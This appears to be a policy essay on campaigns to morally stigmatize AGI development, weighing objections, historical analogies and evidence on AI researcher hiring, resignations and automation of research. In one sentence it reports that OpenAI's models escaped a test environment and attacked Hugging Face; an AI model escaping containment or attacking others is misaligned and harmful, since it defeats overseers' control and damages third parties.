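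About two-thirds of Americans also oppose new data centers, according to ABC News, and even more oppose them in their own communities. Opponents commonly complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution, and a town with those complaints has no reason to object if the company builds in the next county. Opposition this broad may still give politicians a reason to avoid associating with the industry.

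### Four objections

Many critics doubt that AI could become as shameful as nerve gas, because so many people find it useful. They expect the public to blame the firm that sells a sexual chatbot, while respectable AI companies join in condemning it. The internet and video games survived similar scandals. One critic compared advanced AI to a bomb that produces gold until it grows too large, which gives every company a reason to make the next one slightly bigger. Miller replied that the benefits of AGI are speculative, and that he does not object to narrow tools such as self-driving cars.

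The problem with this reply is that frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, do not develop AGI separately from useful products. The model that helps someone write a letter is also a step toward AGI, and that person's subscription pays for the next step. Tobacco companies became disreputable while millions still bought cigarettes, but many smokers wished they could quit. Few people who use AI at work seem to want to stop using it.

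Another objection is that a small movement loses credibility by condemning people. A critic in the 2025 discussions cited militant vegans, arguing that calling someone evil forces onlookers to choose between accuser and accused, and that they side with the accused when hardly anyone shares the accuser's view. He also said the public takes extinction seriously partly because leading AI scientists and executives have said it is possible, so the movement would be attacking people whose statements support its case. Miller answered that most people already worry about AI but do not realize they are the majority. Also, most people eat meat, but most have no part in building AI. He thinks politeness damages credibility too, because nobody believes a warning about mortal danger from someone who stays friends with those causing it.

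The polls partly support both men. Worry about AI is far too common for the comparison with vegans to hold, but Miller needs a majority that condemns the builders, and so far the polls show only a majority that worries about the results. His tone could also produce backlash. An OpenAI safety researcher who joined the discussion said that comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk to the people making them. In *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI*, a critic warns that Miller's appeal to conservatives, which lists ways AI could be used against them, might lead liberals to support AI. The parties currently differ only modestly, with Democrats more worried.

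Politicians most often object that China would continue developing advanced AI. If only American companies lost staff and money, Chinese ones could catch up, and the work might move somewhere with less outside scrutiny. Miller replied in 2023 that the United States was the only significant competitor and that its companies were driving the race, so they should stop first. His claim about competitors is out of date, since American and Chinese companies now train almost all of the world's most-used models. He also argues that stigma can cross borders and make a treaty possible.

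The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason for doubt. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. According to one of them, the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control failed because the Soviets suspected it would preserve American dominance. A campaign that Chinese officials could present as an American attempt to hold China back would face the same suspicion, and the survey experiments on human rights criticism suggest that many Chinese citizens would react badly to it. Chinese scientists would probably have to make the case themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a worldwide halt and acknowledges that this would give up America's lead. Many Americans would accept that, but more Democrats than Republicans. According to Pew Research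 Center (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats think it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

Finally, some people at the companies say they are there to make AI safer. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains why he left a foundation that funds work on AI risk to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. If shame drives out people like him, their replacements may care less about safety. An Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable said in the 2025 discussions that he believed his work reduced the risk of extinction overall, but he put the chance that it was a terrible mistake at about 25 percent.

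Miller answers that concerned people have spent a decade working inside the companies and that capabilities have still outrun safety. In his view, safety teams mostly lend the companies respectability. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, describe a related argument that safety techniques make AI systems more reliable and so easier to sell, and that by preventing small accidents they may also prevent the public alarm that would lead to a ban. Neither argument is conclusive, because the value of insiders depends on whether they can stop a dangerous project, and outsiders can seldom see how much influence insiders have.

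### Whom to target

People who favor some stigma disagree about who should bear it. Miller's broadest proposal would stigmatize everyone associated with AGI, including investors, lobbyists and the companies' own safety staff. Another participant in the 2025 discussions wanted to shame only people responsible for building frontier systems and to spare those who work on self-driving cars or try to stop AGI. Miller largely agreed, which suggests his position is narrower than his language implies.

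Others would condemn the work without condemning the people who do it. They would tell researchers that their project may be an atrocity, but think that calling the researchers evil closes off conversation and makes them less likely to change their minds. Miller regards this as a euphemism. He argues that people naturally pass moral judgment on people, and that a warning without blame sounds insincere. But he would also welcome back anyone who quits and speaks out against a former employer, much as Braithwaite advised doing with offenders. That offer makes most sense if the shame attaches to the work rather than to the person.

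Others would blame only chief executives. The critic who brought up vegans pointed out that campaigns against weapons and tobacco targeted leaders and companies and mostly left scientists alone, so nobody knows whether shaming researchers works. Virologists are a partial exception. Their experience suggests that condemnation can scare scientists off a subject, but can also fall on many who never did the disputed experiments. Executives are the fairer target, as leaders usually are, but they are harder to influence than a new graduate choosing between job offers.

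The two sides disagree partly about how much blame AI workers deserve. An Anthropic employee argued that taking a job at an AI company is less of a moral failing than joining a tobacco company, since most AI staff do not believe they are doing harm. Miller replied that tobacco work looks worse only because campaigners have already made it shameful. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, he said, and superintelligence could kill 8 billion. His comparison persuades only people who already accept that risk. Researchers who doubt it will think the accusation is false and feel no shame, so campaigners have a reason to argue about the danger first.

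### AI compared with the four earlier cases

Five features seem to have affected how far stigma went in the earlier cases.

| Case | Clear category | Visible victims | Substitutes | Military value | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Mostly, with tear gas as a borderline case | Some soldiers; civilians mostly imagined | High explosives | Limited | Any state with a chemical industry |
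| Landmines | Yes | Many, including survivors at the talks | Partial | Modest until the war in Ukraine | Many states and firms |
| Tobacco marketing | Yes | Many smokers | Price discounts, vapes, pouches | None | A few large firms |
| Gain-of-function research | No | None proven | Safer methods, though scientists dispute their value | Little | Perhaps a dozen laboratories |
| Advanced AI | No | Scattered | None as general | High | A few firms, mostly American or Chinese |

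AI's weakest point as a target for stigma is that the category is unclear. Hatz notes critics' point that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, while AI is used across the whole economy and is hard to detect. A campaign could draw the line at a certain amount of computing power, but the public can't easily follow a technical threshold like that, as with failure rates for smart mines. It could also draw the line at systems that outperform people at most work, but companies could argue endlessly about whether they had reached it. The American ban on gain-of-function research caught tuberculosis researchers because officials were applying a vague label.

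Campaigners also lack victims to point to, because the deaths that people who fear superintelligence most are warning about have not happened. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents will change this, because companies can describe a small one as a glitch they have fixed, and a very large one might come too late. They think that mass unemployment would be harder to explain away and could bring labor unions into a movement for a ban. But their strategy would mean allowing rapid automation, or even speeding it up, so that workers become angry enough to act. They admit that this is ethically dubious and that campaigners who had done nothing to protect jobs would have trouble leading the workers who lost them.

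The small number of suppliers favors campaigners more, since only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, and they depend on a small group of specialists and chip makers. But AI's military value works against a campaign, as landmines' military value did when Russia's neighbors left the landmine treaty. Governments expect AI to help with intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons, and unlike poison gas, it does not seem awkward to use.

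### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Campaigners have already tried to stigmatize one use of AI. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, with the help of Jody Williams, who had led the campaign against landmines. They want a treaty against weapons that select and attack people without meaningful human control. This narrow target avoids the problem of condemning AI as a whole, although people can disagree about what counts as "meaningful" control.

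The campaign against autonomous weapons made early progress among researchers. In 2018, more than 50 of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms manufacturer. Within days, its president promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons, and the researchers called off the boycott. Thousands of AI researchers signed a pledge that year not to help make such weapons. Neither promise required much change, since KAIST said it had never planned to build autonomous weapons and most signatories worked on other things. Google also promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, but it dropped that commitment in 2025, when governments were spending heavily on military AI.

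Governments have moved more slowly. Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the same consensus rules that had frustrated the landmine campaign, and had produced no treaty by the end of 2025. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN resolution calling for further consultations, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Meanwhile, pressing military need has led both sides in Ukraine to adopt part of the technology before the stigma was established. Both have used drones that can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts off the pilot.

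Public unease about AI-controlled weapons is more common than condemnation of the research behind them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, separates people who think it always wrong to let a machine decide who dies from people who object only because the weapons might fail or kill civilians. Better engineering could win over the second group. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll taken during a dispute over whether Anthropic could restrict military use of its models, only 21 percent of Americans favored deploying AI-controlled weapons. Another 49 percent supported researching them without deploying them, so about 70 percent accept research into a use of AI that campaigners have condemned for years.

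## What stigma could do to AI researchers' jobs and recruitment

Frontier AI developers can't train more people who know how to build the best models as quickly as they can order more chips. Zeki Data, a British company that analyzes hiring, counts about 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten leading AI companies, and far fewer lead the work. This scarcity is why campaigners like Miller put so much hope in shaming staff.

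Stigma could affect AI researchers at several points in their careers. Students might not apply to AI companies, or might ask for more pay. Staff might quit. Future employers, universities and conferences might welcome people from AI companies or hold the work against them, which people have reason to consider when choosing a first job.

### Project Maven and what followed

The best-known case of AI workers changing what their employer does is at Google, which was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven. The project used AI to analyze drone footage and could have improved the targeting of strikes. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and warning that it would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development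 of machine-learning software*, 2018). A dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a second petition (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI whose purpose is to injure people.

For every employee who resigned, more than 300 signed the letter and stayed, so the protest worked mainly through people who still had influence inside the company. Google also gave up very little, since the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first and Google kept working on it until it expired in 2019. Like Motorola with its mine parts, Google dropped a tiny business to protect a large one. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, including the defense software company Palantir, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would keep selling to the military.

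Google's restraint ended once military AI became valuable. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that after 2018 the company won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract, removed the language about weapons from its AI principles and supplied its Gemini model to three million Pentagon personnel. In April 2026 more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged Pichai to refuse classified work, arguing that Google could not monitor how the military used its models on networks cut off from the internet. The Decoder reports that Google signed a classified contract the same day, allowing the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful government purpose".

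The 2026 letter had about a seventh as many signatures as the 2018 one, at a company roughly twice the size. But the organizers had little time to collect more before Google signed its Pentagon agreement, and their supporters were mostly AI specialists, whom Google would find harder to replace. Staff who wanted to avoid military work also had fewer places to go than in 2018. OpenAI had its own Pentagon agreement, though it kept control of its safety systems. Google agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

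IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* (2026) reports that a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind wrote of feeling "incredibly ashamed" to work there. Campaigners hope to produce that feeling, but here it came from one Pentagon contract rather than from building advanced AI.

Surveys also find that AI researchers object to particular uses of AI. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed working on lethal autonomous weapons but were much less opposed to other military work, especially logistics. Around the same time, Catherine Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States, and about three-quarters felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the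 Pentagon. Both surveys are old, and neither included a question about whether building more capable AI is itself wrong.

### Who applies

There is very little direct evidence that disapproval has deterred people from applying to AI companies. The companies do not publish application numbers, and there appears to be no study comparing recruitment before and after a scandal. The closest precedent is Facebook's reported trouble attracting top candidates after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, though Facebook kept growing.

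Public opinion has turned against AI since 2022, but this evidently has not stopped OpenAI and Anthropic from hiring. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports Zeki's estimate that the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent a year at Anthropic since 2022. Both companies started small, and they might have grown faster if the public had liked AI better.

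Experienced engineers could probably move to other technology jobs as easily as Miller expects, but new graduates would find it harder. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks technology jobs, estimates that entry-level hiring is about 65 percent below its 2019 level at twelve large technology companies and 76 percent below at young start-ups. Since 2022, the share of engineers who specialize in AI has grown by 39 percent, while cybersecurity jobs have grown by about 3 percent. A graduate who turns down an AI job on principle therefore gives up more than a graduate would have in 2019.

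Some graduates have responded to the shortage of jobs by founding companies. The 2025 graduates of the best American computer science programs were twice as likely as the 2022 graduates to call themselves founders. Many of these start-ups presumably build on the leading AI companies' models, so their founders may avoid the stigma of working for those companies while still contributing to their revenue.

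### What pay they ask for

If stigma made AI work less attractive, companies would have to pay more, as in the experiments on immoral work. The increase would be hard to detect in salaries, because competition for a few specialists has already pushed pay so high. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports that some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more to stop staff from joining a start-up founded by its former chief scientist.

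The companies could also afford a large premium. If stigma led a researcher who earns $1 million a year to demand 30 percent more, the raise would cost $300,000 a year. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, worth about $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The agents cost OpenAI less than their list price, but a company that spends this much would not abandon a project over a 30 percent raise.

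Meta may be the closest to a disreputable employer among the large AI companies, and its record fits the theory only loosely. It made some of the highest offers in the industry, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that several of its recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. But Meta hired about three researchers and engineers for every one it lost in 2025, and the recruits may have left because of its management or weaker models.

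Anthropic seemed to benefit from the opposite effect, in which admired work attracts people. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers in 2025, yet the company kept its staff better than its rivals did. By 2026 it was harder to credit Anthropic's mission for its retention. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* cites an engineer's comment that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI company, and Amodei was said to worry that new recruits were coming for the money.

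### Staff move to the company they trust most

SignalFire (2025) found that 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. These figures describe Anthropic's small early staff, before the largest pay offers, and SignalFire did not update them in its 2026 report.

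According to Zeki's more recent figures, Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left in 2025, and OpenAI hired 5.7. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026. Of the people who left DeepMind over the previous year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. So at least 60 percent joined a direct competitor, and some of the rest founded AI companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start one that is now valued at $5.1 billion.

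Current and former DeepMind staff attributed departures to rivals' pay, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Zeki's founder also pointed to tighter limits on publishing research. None of these reasons involves shame, but they do show that researchers will leave an employer over something other than money, since limits on publishing don't reduce their pay.

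Companies also recruit on moral grounds. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, reportedly out of concern that OpenAI was growing too fast without enough safeguards. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety research, joined Anthropic after complaining that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Anthropic's interviewers reportedly test whether candidates are worried enough about AI. If campaigners made all AI development shameful, the company with the best reputation for caution might gain staff, because people could feel better about doing the same kind of work there.

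Suppose disapproval leads ten researchers to leave the least trusted company, and nine of them join the most trusted one, so the industry loses only one. In the earlier formula for relocation, *d* is 0.9, so total risk falls only if *r*, the relative risk of the moved work, is below about 1.1. The new employer may well be more careful, in which case risk does fall. But a stronger competitor could also push everyone to go faster, and *r* would have to include that effect.

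### Public resignations

In February 2026 several AI researchers resigned publicly. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes how Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left and warned in a letter that "the world is in peril". He did not say exactly why he was leaving, but wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and published an essay in *The New York Times* objecting to its advertising plans and to the risk that ChatGPT would manipulate users. Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI left the same week, but founders leave start-ups for many reasons. Of these four, only Hitzig gave a clear objection, which was to a way of making money from AI.

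Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was closer to what campaigners want. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and considered neither company responsible. He said that OpenAI staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were racing to be first because they thought no rival would be as careful. He urged other researchers to consider whether to carry on "because 'it's happening anyway'" or to demand different conditions.

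Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Such people already believe their work is dangerous, so a campaign to change their minds would have to persuade them that their reason for staying is wrong.

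Coxon's departure probably mattered more as a public signal than as a loss of labor, since Anthropic can replace one researcher. *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that public attention to AI risk surged after his post, helped by company chief executives who called for a slowdown. A resignation can therefore have an effect through lawmakers, even if it does not slow the company directly.

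### The employee letter

In July 2026, staff at the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. More than 1,300 people had signed it by September. The signatories say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed, so this was not a revolt against management. The statement doesn't call the work shameful. Its argument is that nobody can stop alone, which also gives the signatories a reason to stay in their jobs. Someone who accepts that argument will want a treaty or a law, and may consider a campaign to shame individual researchers irrelevant.

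The signatories were also a small minority of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a July 28 count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff. The staff totals include salespeople and lawyers, whom the organizers may not have approached, and senior researchers were much more likely to sign. So concern is strongest among the people the companies would find hardest to replace, but it has led most of them to ask for coordination rather than leave.

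### How others treat people who worked there

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which an employer outside AI turned someone down for having worked at a leading AI company. Well-known people who have left these companies have done well. Lilian Weng, for example, left Thinking Machines, an AI start-up she co-founded, and within days was reported to be returning to OpenAI. But competitors want such prominent people whatever the public thinks, and ordinary engineers who leave quietly do not make the news.

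The clearest harm to researchers who leave has come from their former employers. DeepMind reportedly used contracts that kept some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, while still paying them. In 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticize it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left over safety, refused to sign, and OpenAI later dropped the rule. Leaving would be even harder if the public also shunned former staff, a problem with permanent shame that Goffman's work suggests. Miller's offer to welcome those who speak out would help people like Coxon, but not someone who wants to change jobs without a public fight.

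Universities train most AI researchers, so they could make the work shameful, but at present they treat it as a success. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 percent in 2004. Industry's hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006. The senior signatories of the July letter include Dawn Song of Berkeley, now a vice president at Meta, Anca Dragan of Berkeley, now at Google, and Boaz Barak of Harvard, now at OpenAI. Students who see professors take these jobs are unlikely to think them disgraceful.

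The medical journals *PLOS Medicine* and *BMJ* stopped considering research funded by tobacco companies in 2010 and 2013, respectively. The main AI conferences, by contrast, publish AI companies' papers and accept their sponsorship. Judging by the complaints at DeepMind, some researchers would care a good deal if the conferences refused those papers. But the companies already keep much of their most valuable work secret, and DeepMind reportedly delays some sensitive papers by six months. A ban would therefore mostly block work the companies are willing to share, including safety research that outsiders can use.

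### If the cautious leave first

The economist Albert Hirschman described a related problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organization gets worse, the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so it loses the people most likely to complain.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 would speak up against a dangerous decision. Stigma drives out 100 of those 200 and only 20 of the other 800. The company then hires 120 replacements who don't mind the stigma, of whom perhaps six would speak up. It still has 1,000 researchers and has hardly slowed, but only about 106 of them would speak up, down from 200.

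Some evidence supports this kind of sorting. In a survey by Schneider and colleagues, people who cared less about acting morally were more willing to work in firms and industries that others considered immoral. The AI companies may differ, because many of their staff think they are reducing the danger from AI, and a person with strong scruples can hold that view. Whether staff leave might also depend more on savings, family or visas than on caution.

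So far, cautious employees do not seem to have left in large numbers. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. OpenAI increased its safety work after July 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that staff contributions to safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, partly because of new recruits and transfers. If stigma had kept those recruits away, OpenAI would have had more trouble responding.

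Losing cautious staff matters less if they had no influence, and Google's 2026 contract suggests that companies can ignore objectors when enough money or power is at stake. The loss matters more if those staff are outsiders' only source of information. The public knows what Hubinger and Marks believe because they work at Anthropic and were willing to say it.

### When agents do the research

Withholding labor hurts a company only while it needs that labor, and AI systems are doing a growing share of the research. OpenAI calculated in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. It also said it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

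According to OpenAI's November figures, in October agents working without help completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. Success rates ranged by type of task from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

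When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without them. A campaign that drove away four in ten researchers would then leave the company no worse off than before it had agents, and no campaign against an industry seems to have driven away nearly that many. But the question was hypothetical, and people may value colleagues more once they have lost them.

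For now, automation could also make some people more important. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. People still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning is a minimal share of what its agents produce. If a few hundred people make those decisions, losing them would set a company back more than losing thousands of programmers. They are also the richest people in the field and would lose the most status by leaving.

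Some researchers told Axios that they expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of their work, which gives them a reason to earn as much as they can now. Automation would also limit the time campaigners have to deter people from these jobs. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while the campaign against the tobacco industry took decades to make cigarette companies disreputable. If AI companies soon stop needing most of their researchers, a stigma that grew that slowly would come too late to deter them.
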